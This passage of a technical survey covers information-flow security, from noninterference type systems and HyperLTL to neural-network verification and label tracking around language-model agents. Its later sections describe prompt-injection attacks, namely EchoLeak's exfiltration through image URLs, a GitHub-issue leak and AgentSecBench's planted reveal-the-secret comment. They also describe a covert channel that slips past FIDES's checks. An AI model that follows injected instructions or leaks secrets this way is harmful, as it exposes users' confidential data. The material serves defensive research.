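Denning and Denning argued only informally that their conditions on labels make a program secure. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, turned the conditions into a type system and proved that it works. A compiler normally uses types to reject mistakes such as adding a number to a word. Here the types are security labels, and each variable has a fixed one. With the two labels L and H, an expression counts as high if it reads any high variable, and the rules come to this:

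| Command | Rule |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | if e is high, x must be high |
| `if e then c1 else c2` | if e is high, neither c1 nor c2 may assign to a low variable |
| `while e do c` | if e is high, c may not assign to a low variable |
| `c1; c2` | c1 and c2 must each pass |

The first rule controls explicit flows, and the next two control implicit ones. For example, the rules reject `if x = 1 then y := 1 else y := 0` when x is high and y is low, and accept it for every other choice of labels.

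The theorem concerns two runs of a program that passes. If their starting memories agree on all low variables, and both runs finish, their final memories also agree on all low variables. The proof follows the two runs command by command:

- An assignment to a low variable uses an expression that reads only low variables, so both runs store the same value. An assignment to a high variable changes nothing low.
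- If the test of a branch is low, both runs take the same branch, and the argument continues inside it.
- If the test is high, the runs may take different branches, but neither branch can assign to a low variable.

Loops work the same way. The proof depends on two lemmas, which are essentially Bell and LaPadula's rules against reading up and writing down, applied to single expressions and commands.

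Earlier attempted proofs defined program execution with a label on every value and updated the labels by Denning's rules. Volpano and colleagues objected that this assumes those rules are correct. Their theorem is about ordinary runs without labels, so it can justify rules that look wrong. One such rule lets a program create a temporary low variable inside a branch on a secret. Information about the secret flows into that variable, but the flow is harmless because the branch can't copy it to any low variable that outlasts the branch.

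A compiler can carry out the whole check automatically. The price is that it rejects some secure programs, such as this one:

```
l := h
l := 0
```

The low variable l always ends as 0, so an observer who sees only its final value learns nothing about h. But the rules reject the program, because the first line breaks the rule for assignments and the rules don't account for the second line overwriting l. They also reject a program that branches on a secret and sets l to 1 in both branches.

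Better rules could accept these examples, but no automatic check can accept exactly the secure programs. Suppose a computation that uses no secrets comes before the line `l := h`. The program leaks if the computation finishes and satisfies the theorem's condition if it runs forever, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a computation finishes.

### Two copies in one program

Self-composition, which Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011) describe in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, starts from the definition of noninterference instead of from labels. Take a program that obviously leaks:

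```
if h = 1 then l := 1 else l := 0
```

1. Copy the program and rename every variable in the copy, so that h becomes h′ and l becomes l′.
2. Put the copy after the original. The two share no variables, so neither can affect the other.
3. Assume that l = l′ at the start, and assume nothing about h and h′.
4. Assert that l = l′ at the end.

The result is a single program:

```
assume l = l′
if h = 1 then l := 1 else l := 0
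if h′ = 1 then l′ := 1 else l′ := 0
assert l = l′
```

An ordinary verification tool can now search for starting values that make the assertion fail. It finds h = 1 and h′ = 0, for which the program ends with l = 1 and l′ = 0. These values correspond to two runs of the original program, one with each secret, whose outputs differ.

The same four steps accept `l := h; l := 0`, because l and l′ both end as 0. They can also be used when the program is allowed to release some information about h. For example, if the observer may learn whether h is odd or even, the engineer adds the assumption that h and h′ are both odd or both even.

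Reid's reading note *Secure information flow by self composition* describes type systems as sound but incomplete, and self-composition as sound and complete but often undecidable and not obviously compositional. With self-composition, the assertion holds exactly when the program is secure, but no tool can always determine whether it holds, and proofs about two parts of a program may not combine into a proof about the whole.

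Placing one copy after the other can also make easy proofs hard. Consider a loop that adds up n public numbers:

```
s := 0; i := 0
while i < n do { s := s + a[i]; i := i + 1 }
```

This program contains no secrets, but to prove s = s′ at the end, a tool that analyzes the first copy before the second has to establish that each computes the sum of the numbers. If the copies alternate, each running one pass through the loop at a time, the tool only needs to show that i = i′ and s = s′ after every pass. A type check can find the parts of a program that no secret influences, so that only the rest needs two separate copies.

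The equations i = i′ and s = s′ form an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Invariants are the standard way to prove safety properties. Clarkson and Schneider also use them for all k-safety hyperproperties, since each is equivalent to a safety property of k copies of the system. The method is relatively complete, meaning that if the requirement holds, some invariant proves it, provided one can also prove the necessary facts about the data. Clarkson and Schneider have no such method for hypersafety in general, since some safety hyperproperties need an unlimited number of copies.

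Each added copy multiplies the number of states that an enumerating tool must check. A system with 20 bits of memory has about a million states, so two copies have about a trillion and three have about 10¹⁸. This is a strong reason to look for invariants, which cover all these states without listing them.

### Requirements in HyperLTL

Self-composition needs somebody to choose the assumption and the assertion. HyperLTL is a language for stating the whole requirement, so that a tool can do the rest. It builds on linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe a single trace with operators such as G, "in every state from now on", and X, "in the next state". Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, added names for traces and the quantifiers ∀, "for every trace", and ∃, "for some trace". Observational determinism then takes one line:

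```
∀π. ∀π′.  inL(π) = inL(π′)  →  G ( outL(π) = outL(π′) )
```

Here inL and outL stand for the low inputs and low outputs in the current state. The condition on inputs has no G in front of it, so it applies only to the first state. A password checker fails this requirement, but adding the assumption X ( ok(π) ↔ ok(π′) ), where ok records whether the password was correct, limits the comparison to runs in which the checker gives the same answer. Everything else the observer sees must still match.

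The formula compares traces state by state, so it is sensitive to the number of steps. Clarkson and colleagues give the example `while h > 0 do h := h − 1`. This loop never changes a low variable, so it satisfies observational determinism, although someone who timed it could estimate h. If `l := 1` follows the loop, the program violates the formula, because l changes after a number of steps that depends on h. The version of observational determinism that ignores repeated states would accept the program, and so would the type system.

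For systems with finitely many states, a computer can always decide whether a HyperLTL formula holds, but the time and memory it needs depend on the quantifiers. Formulas with only ∀, such as observational determinism, need the least. The checker searches for a pair of runs that violates the formula, which takes time polynomial in the number of states and very little memory. Generalized noninterference has the pattern ∀∀∃, and each switch between ∀ and ∃ makes checking harder, because the checker must show that every pair of runs has a matching third run. Clarkson and colleagues built a prototype whose running time grows exponentially with program size and doubly exponentially with formula length, and they call it impractical for real-world programs.

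Designers may also want to know whether one requirement implies another, which depends only on the formulas. An algorithm can decide whether some system satisfies a HyperLTL formula if all the formula's ∃ quantifiers come before its ∀ quantifiers, but no algorithm can do so for every HyperLTL formula. *MGHyper* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and Hans) presents a tool that searches for a system that satisfies a formula, first with one trace, then with two, and so on. The tool showed that none of three versions of observational determinism implies generalized noninterference, taking under 0.05 seconds per check.

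A system with only two runs can satisfy observational determinism but violate generalized noninterference. In one run the high input, low input and low output are all 0, and in the other they are all 1. Observational determinism holds because it only compares runs with the same low input. Generalized noninterference fails because no run combines the high input 0 with the low output 1. The program only repeats the low input, and the observer learns the secret because the two inputs always match.

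### When a matching run has to exist

Lamport and Schneider use the temporal logic TLA to construct the third run that generalized noninterference requires. They define its state in terms of the other two runs and check that the result obeys the system's rules.

Their first example, a system called Tiny, alternates between showing a public value and reading a secret one, and both values are arbitrary. Its state consists of the last output, the last input and a bit for the kind of step that comes next. The third run needs the outputs of run 1 and the inputs of run 2, so they define it as follows:

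```
out3  = out1
in3   = in2
next3 = next2
```

Suppose runs 1 and 2 produce outputs and read secrets at the same steps. Run 3 then does the same at each step, so it is a possible run of Tiny, and the proof is complete.

Runs in TLA need not stay synchronized, however. The logic always allows a step that leaves a system's own variables unchanged, since something else in the world may change during that step. If run 2 pauses for one such step, it reads its next secret just as run 1 produces its next output. Run 3 would then have to read a secret and produce an output in the same step, which Tiny never does.

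Lamport and Schneider compare a trace in TLA to a film of an execution, in which several frames may show the same state. Their definition of generalized noninterference is about executions, so one can first align the films by repeating frames. This also gives a better answer for their second example, Little, which reads any number of secrets between two outputs. If every step were visible, a gap between outputs would reveal that a secret had arrived, even though the outputs do not depend on the secrets.

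Sometimes the third run depends on what happened earlier in the other two, so the prover adds auxiliary variables to record the necessary history. The result usually applies to a design, not to finished code, so someone still has to show that the code preserves the property.

### Programs with pointers

Most working programs keep data in a heap, memory that they allocate while running and reach through pointers. Two pointers may lead to the same place, so a program that stores a value through one may change what it later reads through the other. *Hyper Separation Logic* (Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier, 2026) gives the first rules for proving properties of such programs that use any combination of ∀ and ∃ over runs. The only earlier logic with this range, Hyper Hoare Logic, did not cover the heap.

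The rules derive statements of the form [P] C [Q], which mean that if the set of possible starting states satisfies P, the set of states that the command C can reach from them satisfies Q. Because P and Q describe sets of states, they can express relations between runs. A "frame rule" lets the prover consider only the memory that C uses, then add a description F of memory that C doesn't use. F can also relate runs, for example by stating that a location holds the same value in all of them. But F can't require that some run exists, because C might never finish in that run.

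Gospodinov and colleagues apply the rules to a program that calls two functions, where l points to public data, h points to secret data, and square brackets read a location:

```
x, y := split(l)
o := compute(x, h)
r := [o] + [y]
```

Suppose that the results of split depend only on the data at l, and that compute satisfies generalized noninterference. Consider two runs with the same public data. By the frame rule, the value at y is still the same in every run after the call to compute. Because compute satisfies generalized noninterference, there is a third run with the secret of the first run and the value at o from the second. Adding the common value at y gives the third run the same result r as the second. The whole program therefore satisfies generalized noninterference, and proving this does not require examining the code of either function.

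Proofs about separate parts combine here because the value at y doesn't vary. In the earlier example of two secure components that leak when connected, each component's free choice changed both outputs. Gospodinov and colleagues checked all their rules in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. One can also use the rules to prove that a program violates generalized noninterference, a claim with the pattern ∃∃∀. Whether the goal is to prove that a program satisfies the property or violates it, somebody has to write a specification for each function first.

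### An operating system kernel

The best-known proof for a complete piece of system software is for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program may use and how programs communicate. In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4, when suitably configured, enforces a form of intransitive noninterference between groups of programs. The proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C that implement the kernel.

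The noninterference proof builds on an earlier proof, which took about 20 person-years, that the C code refines an abstract specification. The new proof establishes noninterference for the specification and then carries the result over to the code. This required using a definition of noninterference that refinement preserves and removing nondeterministic choices from the specification.

The proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware work correctly. It also does not cover timing channels, so information could still leak to a program through how long its own operations take, for example because another program has changed the contents of a shared cache.

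### Every part needs a definition

A proof of noninterference goes through everything a program can do, so it needs an exact definition of every command. Even arrays require care, as an example in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* shows. The array a contains only zeros at first:

```
a[secret] := 1
for each i: if a[i] = 1 then leak := i
```

The first line stores a constant, so a rule that considered only the stored value would allow `a` to be a low array. The loop would then pass too, and `leak` would end up equal to the secret. A correct rule also has to consider the array index where the program stores the value.

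Volpano and colleagues point out that their theorem fails if the language includes a random number generator and a program may store its result in a low variable, because two runs from the same memory can then end with different low values even though nothing leaks. They also found a false theorem in an earlier logic for nondeterministic programs. Their counterexample is a program that chooses nondeterministically between two branches. One sets y to 1, and the other loops forever if x = 1 and otherwise sets y to 2. Under the logic, x does not affect y, but y can end as 1 or 2 when x = 0 and only as 1 when x = 1.

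An agent's program also contains calls to a language model. A type system can handle such a call without any knowledge of the model by treating the reply as high whenever anything in the prompt is high. Under that rule, the scheduling assistant could not send its colleagues any proposal written with the reasons in the prompt, even if the reasons had not affected the proposal. To prove that they had no effect, a verifier would have to compare what the model computes from two different calendars. That computation is exactly defined as arithmetic on the model's weights, but there may be billions of weights, and a developer who rents access to a model usually cannot see them.

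## Bounding what a neural network reveals about secret data

A language model's weights define its computation exactly, but nobody can read them as a specification. No variable in them holds "the reason this slot is busy", so a type checker has nothing to track. Storek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF* that any token of the prompt can influence any token of the reply. A type system therefore has to treat the whole reply as high if any part of the prompt is high.

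A small example shows why the connections inside a network are a poor guide to what it reveals. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network receives a secret number h and a public number l, and computes

```
y = ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) − h + l
```

ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) equals h, so the terms in h cancel and y = l. The output reveals nothing about h, even though h enters the network by three routes. If the weight on the third route were −0.99 instead of −1, the output would be l + 0.01h, and anyone who knew l could work out h from the output. A rule about labels would reject both networks, because they have the same connections and differ only in one weight.

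### Verifying two copies of a network

Self-composition can distinguish such networks. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) linked the inputs of two copies of a classifier and gave the pair to Marabou, a solver for neural networks. One of their requirements is global fairness, which means that two people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, but are close in every other respect must get the same class. If "close" means identical, this is noninterference, with the attribute as the secret and the class as the output.

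If "close" allows small differences, only a network that gives everybody the same class can pass, because any other network will put some pair of nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of the line between "good" and "bad" credit risks. Athavale and colleagues therefore compare only pairs in which the network classifies at least one person with high confidence.

The tested networks had up to 50 neurons. For a credit-risk network, the solver took about 10 seconds to prove that gender never changes a classification made with more than 50% confidence. For a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, it took 26 seconds to find a pair of inputs for which ethnicity changed the class despite 99% confidence. Proving that this never happens above 99.9% confidence took 171 minutes. That last result is a weak secrecy guarantee, because the class may still depend on ethnicity whenever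 the network is less confident than that.

The running times vary so much because of the ReLUs. Once the solver fixes whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs 0, the network becomes linear arithmetic. In the example above, if h is positive in both copies, then y = h − 0 − h + l = l, which proves that case. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ cases, so two copies of a network with 50 ReLUs allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Solvers skip most of them, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular types of network, so no known method is fast in every case.

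Faster tools compute approximate bounds. Suppose h lies between −1 and 1. Each ReLU in the example then outputs a number between 0 and 1, so its output can differ by at most 1 between the two copies, while h can differ by up to 2. Adding these up, a tool would compute that the two values of y differ by at most 4. The true difference is 0, so this bound is correct but too loose to rule out a leak, and the tool would raise a false alarm. The tool can then split the problem into cases, for example by the sign of h, and compute a tighter bound for each.

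Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. They check that similar inputs always produce similar outputs. Their tool, SABRE, tracks the difference between the two copies at each neuron and splits the problem into cases by whether that difference is positive or negative. It starts from the bounds of an earlier tool, RaVeN, and splits only where those bounds fail. The table counts the problems that either step solved.

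| Network's task | Neurons | Time limit | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 7 minutes | 109 of 230 |
| Handwritten digits, smaller network | 1,034 | 10 minutes | 85 of 156 |
| Handwritten digits, larger network | 9,518 | 10 minutes | 50 of 156 |
| Photographs of objects | 4,862 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 33 of 158 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 42 of 117 |

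In total, the tools solved 319 of 817 problems, or 39%. The image problems with digits and objects were also narrow, because both inputs had to match the same given picture to within about 5% of the brightness range at every pixel.

Language models are far beyond this scale. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes verifying networks with more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge, and language models can have billions of weights. The secret is also harder to handle, because replacing "team meeting" with "job interview" is not a small change to the input. In one test, SABRE solved 41 of 45 problems when an eighth of the inputs could vary, but 24 when all of them could.

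Even a tight bound might not protect much. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If changing the secret moves no score by more than δ, it changes each token's probability by a factor of at most e^(2δ). The probability of a whole reply of n tokens can then change by a factor of up to e^(2δn). With δ = 0.01 and 500 tokens, this is e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the bound does not rule out an observer becoming almost certain of the secret.

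Another option is to build networks that are easier to verify. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses networks made of logic gates, which translate directly into formulas for a standard solver. It checks fairness and robustness over pairs of inputs, and presents the work as a first step.

### When the secret is a training record

In the work so far, the secret is part of the network's input, but it can also be a record in the training data. *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues, 2023) requires a classifier to give every input in a chosen neighbourhood the same class, and to give that class again after retraining with any one record removed. If observers see only the class, the answers for these inputs cannot reveal whether a particular person's record was in the data. Unlike differential privacy,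 the property does not require noise.

Checking this property directly means training one network on all the data and one for each record left out, or 32,562 networks for a set of US census records. The researchers' program, Sphynx, trains about 7% of the networks and uses them to predict an interval for each weight that should contain its value in every network. It then checks, in a single calculation, that all choices of weights within these intervals give the same class. Sphynx rejects classifiers that are private if the intervals are too wide, and it may miss a network that would have given a different class if they are too narrow.

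On networks with 100 to 200 hidden neurons, Sphynx was correct in 93.3% of cases. Each check took about a second or less, compared with five minutes to nearly six hours for checking every network. But in 1.1% of cases Sphynx wrongly labeled a classifier private, so that label is strong evidence of privacy but not proof.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) extend the idea to all possible inputs in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*. For each class, their system LUCID computes a confidence limit above which removing any one record never changes the network's answer. If the network's confidence is above the limit for its chosen class, LUCID returns that class. For other inputs, LUCID picks a class at random, and at its strictest setting this choice ignores the network's answer.

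The analysis took 4.8 hours on average for similarly small networks. The strictest setting reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 14.3 and 2.7 points for two methods of differentially private training with ε = 1. But those two methods give a stronger guarantee, because they protect the records in any dataset, while LUCID considers only the removal of one record from the dataset at hand.

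Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also tried the obvious alternative of keeping all the networks and comparing their answers to every query. This lowered accuracy by only 0.12 points, but each query took 25 seconds.

### Keeping the secret out of the computation

If the secret never reaches a model's weights, engineers don't need to analyse them. Suppose a law firm wants a model that can draw on its clients' documents, but some lawyers may see only client A's. The firm starts with a base model trained only on public text. For each client, it trains a separate module, called an adapter, on that client's documents. When a lawyer restricted to client A's documents asks a question, the software loads only the base model and client A's adapter.

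The reply then depends only on the base weights, module A, the prompt and random numbers. Changing client B's documents changes only module B, which the software has not loaded, so every possible reply keeps exactly the same probability. This is probabilistic noninterference with client B's documents as the secret. It holds for a network of any size, and proving it requires checking only the training process and the software that loads the modules.

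Those checks still need care, because client B's documents could influence the answers about client A if the firm trained module A from a model that had already learned from those documents. The same could happen if engineers chose the training settings by testing on all clients' documents, or if a program trained on all of them decided which module to load.

Separation also reduces quality wherever the clients' documents have something useful in common. Module A cannot learn from client B's contracts how the firm usually words a clause, even if the wording is not secret. Lawyers who work for several clients need several modules at once. Training a model for every combination of clients soon becomes impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each new client, so the software has to combine modules that were never trained together. The combined modules may give worse answers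 than one model trained on all the permitted documents. Separate modules also don't protect client A's documents from someone who is allowed to use module A but should not see every document it was trained on.

The same reasoning applies to prompts. In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) consider software that removes unauthorised records before the prompt reaches the model. They prove that if the remaining text is independent of the secret given the permitted information, then so is the reply. This condition is demanding. Removing the interview from the scheduling assistant's calendar would not satisfy it if an email in the same prompt still mentioned the interview.

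### Estimating which inputs mattered

Some tasks require the model to read the secret. Under the cautious rule for labels, a summary of twenty emails is confidential if any one of them is, even if that email contributed nothing to it. Costa and colleagues mention several proposals for passing labels through a language model. A finer rule would keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the reply, which requires a way to measure influence.

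Storek and colleagues start from the model's Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if each input changed by a tiny amount. They use it to compute an upper bound on the Shannon information that an output carries about small changes to a passage of the prompt. They checked a proof of "local geometric soundness" in the proof assistant Lean. In their own tests on prompt injection and privacy leaks, the method found nearly all the harmful flows. Combined with small language models that decide what to release, it matched or beat GPT-5.5 as a judge, at up to 81 times lower token cost.

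The bound is local, meaning that it covers only small changes to the secret. For example, a network that computes ReLU(h − 1) outputs 0 at h = 0. Tiny changes to h have no effect there, so the Jacobian is zero, but at h = 3 the output is 2. Secrets in a prompt differ by whole words, so a bound that holds close to one calendar entry need not hold for another. For such differences, the evidence comes from the benchmark results, not the proof. Storek and colleagues also found that estimates from a small model carry over to models up to 200 times larger. That would help developers who cannot see a model's weights, but a proof about the small model does not cover the large one.

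Even a perfect measure of influence would leave a problem. Suppose the scheduling assistant is deterministic, and a guard reruns it without the reason to check whether the reason changed the offer. The guard sends the offer if it is unchanged and withholds it otherwise.

| Reason for the busy slot | Offer with the reason | Offer without it | Colleagues receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | 10 | 10 | slot 10 |
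| Confidential interview | 11 | 10 | nothing |

The guard evaluates both offers correctly, but colleagues who know how it works can infer the interview from the missing proposal. This is an implicit flow, because the guard's decision to withhold the offer depends on the secret. Sending slot 10 in both cases would stop the leak, but slot 10 is what the assistant offers when it isn't given the reason. The guard would then do the same thing as the low copy in secure multi-execution, and measuring influence would serve no purpose.

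### How many paired tests are enough

A developer who can prove nothing about a model can still run it on inputs that differ only in the secret and compare the results. The number of runs needed depends on the type of leak.

Some events should never happen, such as a reply that contains the user's password. If this happened in 1% of runs, the probability of n clean runs in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A developer who sees 299 clean runs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so the 80 clean episodes in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a limit of 3.7%.

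Detecting a change in how often a harmless-looking output occurs takes more runs. Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 in 50% of runs when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and in 55% when it is an interview. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The usual formula gives the number of runs for each reason:

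```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05²
  ≈ 1,560
```

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and 80% standards of evidence. The tester needs about 3,120 runs in total. For a difference of one percentage point, the formula gives about 39,200 runs for each reason. Xu's estimate that the number of runs grows as 1/ε² gives the right scale, and these standards multiply it by about four.

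The comparison so far covers only two reasons. With 20 reasons there are 190 pairs, and a tester who checked each pair at the 5% level would expect nine or ten false alarms from an assistant that leaks nothing. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the tester would need to increase the number of runs to about 4,000 for each reason, or 80,000 in total.

### Secrets nobody tested

Passing such a test supports a claim about the prompts and secrets the tester sampled from. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that, in general, a test of a network checks one input rather than the whole set of permitted inputs. For example, an assistant might change its offer only when the calendar mentions one company. If the test calendars do not mention that company, repeating the test on them will never reveal the leak.

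Attackers make the problem worse because they do not choose prompts at random from the tester's list. Suppose one in a thousand ways of wording a request makes the model reveal the password. A tester who tries 299 random wordings has a 74% chance of missing all of them, while an attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Attackers can also do better than random guessing by using each reply to choose the next request. A developer can hire people to attack the system in this way, but if they fail, the developer learns only that those people could not get the password with the time and information they had.

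*AgentSecBench*, by Alpay and Alpay, is a small test based on a definition close to noninterference. If the trusted instructions and the permitted information stay the same, changing the untrusted text must not change the probability of a forbidden event by more than ε. Only one of the three kinds of task in the test concerns confidentiality. In that task, the user asks about one customer's records, but the prompt also contains another customer's secret marker and a comment telling the model to reveal it. Each such prompt is paired with a harmless one that omits both the secret and the comment.

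They ran two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on eight confidentiality tasks under six conditions. The table gives the number of runs in which the reply contained the secret marker.

| Defence | Runs with a leak | Secret removed before the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 16 | no |
| Markers around untrusted text | 9 of 16 | no |
| Filter for suspicious phrases | 2 of 16 | no |
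| Limits on tools | 3 of 16 | no |
| Removal of other customers' records | 0 of 16 | yes |
| All of these together | 0 of 16 | yes |

There were more leaks when the model was told which text was untrusted than when it had no defence, though with 16 runs per condition the difference could be due to chance. By the earlier formula, 0 leaks in 16 runs means only that the leak rate is below about 17%. That bound applies to real use only if the tasks are a random sample of it, but Alpay and Alpay generated them from templates. Their own bound for the average difference between paired prompts allows an error of up to 68 percentage points for 16 pairs at 95% confidence. Reducing this to 5 points would take about 2,950 pairs.

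The pairs also differ slightly from those that noninterference requires. They compare a prompt that contains a secret and an attack with a prompt that contains neither, whereas a direct test would keep the attack in both prompts and change only the secret. This matters little for an exact marker, because a model is very unlikely to invent the same string. But the test counts only exact copies, so a model that paraphrased the secret, or changed its answer in some other way because of it, would pass. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a missing marker does not prove that nothing leaked.

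The last column is the most useful part of the benchmark. If the software has removed every copy of the secret, the model can repeat it only by guessing. Verifying the removal is far better evidence than 16 clean replies, and a developer can do it without knowing anything about the model. But the software must find every copy, which was easy here because each record named its customer and the secret was a distinctive marker. Alpay and Alpay have not yet tested passages that mix permitted and secret material, as ordinary emails often do.

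## Tracking information flow around a language model agent

Many tasks require a model to read secret and public material together, and nobody can yet prove what a large model will do with the secrets. Engineers can instead assume that anything the model writes may reveal anything it has read. They give its output the confidentiality labels of everything in its prompt, a technique called taint tracking, and ordinary software uses those labels to decide where the output may go. A proof of confidentiality then has to cover only the software around the model, even though the model remains unpredictable.

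### Leaks from assistants with valid access

EchoLeak, a flaw that the firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, shows why permission checks are not enough. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and files to answer questions. An outsider could send the user an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the user later asked a question that seemed related to the email, Copilot would read it along with internal documents. Following the instructions, Copilot would put confidential text into the web address of an image. The user's browser would then send the text to the attacker by requesting the image, without the user clicking on anything. Permission checks would not have stopped this, because Copilot was allowed to read every document involved and the user was allowed to see its answer.

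Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A stranger posts an issue, or bug report, in a public repository, asking for information from a private one. An assistant whose user has access to both repositories reads the issue, looks up the private information and posts it in a public comment.

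Labels can stop this attack. The issue is labeled "untrusted" and the private code is labeled "private". Once the assistant has read both, the software blocks it from posting in public. An assistant that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish its task without asking anyone.

Labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. Here, a label is the set of people who may read a piece of text, and anything derived from two texts gets the intersection of their labels:

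{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore can't send Marco a reply without Alex's approval, even if the reply doesn't mention sales. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would include him and the agent could reply on its own.

### Untrusted text and trusted actions

Prompt injection violates integrity noninterference, the counterpart to secrecy. Integrity noninterference requires the agent to take the same trusted actions in any two runs that differ only in untrusted text.

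| | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Must have no influence | private data | untrusted text |
| Must stay the same | what the observer sees | trusted actions, such as payments |
| Label of data from two sources | at least as secret as either | no more trusted than either |

Confidentiality and integrity can be treated with the same mathematics, with untrusted text taking the place of high data for integrity, so one theorem about labels can cover both. But an agent can satisfy one requirement and violate the other. If a stranger's email makes an agent delete a file, the agent violates integrity without revealing anything. The scheduling assistant can violate confidentiality by revealing the reason for a busy slot, even if it has read no untrusted text.

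Strict integrity also rules out useful work. A user who asks an agent to create a calendar event whenever an email proposes a meeting wants untrusted text to influence an action, so somebody has to endorse that influence, as with the password checker.

### Hiding data from the planner

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that tracks labels around an agent. The simplest design keeps one label for the whole conversation history. Each tool result can make that label more restrictive, and nothing relaxes it again, so an agent that reads one untrusted email can't take any consequential action for the rest of the task.

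FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the history, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents just before the call. For example, a user might want three emails forwarded to a colleague:

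```
read_emails(number = 3)           the software stores the result as email_0
send_message(to = colleague, message = email_0)
```

The planner chose both calls without reading the emails, so nothing in them could affect the choice. A policy can require that the recipient and the decision to send be trusted, while allowing the message to be untrusted.

If the user wants a summary, some model has to read the emails. FIDES gives them to an isolated model without tools and stores its answer in another variable, which carries the same labels as the emails. A malicious email could still make the summary wrong or empty, but it couldn't trigger a tool call.

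Sometimes the planner's next step depends on an email's contents. The planner can then use the isolated model to check whether any email proposes a meeting, and restrict the answer to yes or no. FIDES records this restriction in the label, and a policy may allow the planner to act on one untrusted bit but not on untrusted free text. But twenty yes-or-no answers can together distinguish about a million values, so the policy should also limit how many answers the planner may request.

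FIDES can apply two rules before each tool call. A consequential action must come from trusted data, and every recipient of a message must be allowed to read its contents. Costa and colleagues point out that the first rule alone gives a form of robust declassification. The agent may send private data to people who weren't already allowed to read it, but only if no untrusted text influenced the call.

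### Explicit secrecy

The confidentiality property that Costa and colleagues prove is explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Take any run and list the steps it carried out. Then carry out exactly the same steps on data with different secrets. Explicit secrecy requires the visible result to be the same. If g is the combined effect of the steps on the stored data, the condition is:

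```
if d1 and d2 are low-equivalent,
then g(d1) and g(d2) are low-equivalent
```

The program `y := x`, with x secret and y public, fails. Its one step copies x, so the step produces different values of y for different secrets. Denning and Denning's implicit flow passes:

```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

When x = 0, the run executes `y := 1` and then `y := 0`. Repeating those two steps with x = 1 also leaves y at 0. When x = 1, the run executes only `y := 1`, which leaves y at 1 for any x. The program satisfies explicit secrecy even though y reveals x, because the definition doesn't cover how the secret affects which steps run.

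An agent can leak information in the same way under FIDES's rules. Suppose the software has stored two public web pages in variables, and the planner then reads the private reason for a busy slot. The planner sends colleagues the first page if the slot is an ordinary meeting and the second if it is an interview. FIDES allows either message, because each page is public and the rule for recipients covers only the contents of a message, not the choice between messages. With sixteen public pages to choose from, each message could carry four bits.

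Costa and colleagues rejected full noninterference as too restrictive. In their view, it would essentially bar an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that may read secrets. They regard explicit secrecy as a practical compromise and note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, already use it. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are inside a prompt. The proof for FIDES also treats the model as deterministic.

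### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark simulates an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, along with attacks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and a basic agent with GPT-4o as the model. In this table, "checks" means the software enforced policies based on labels, and the last four columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack.

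| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

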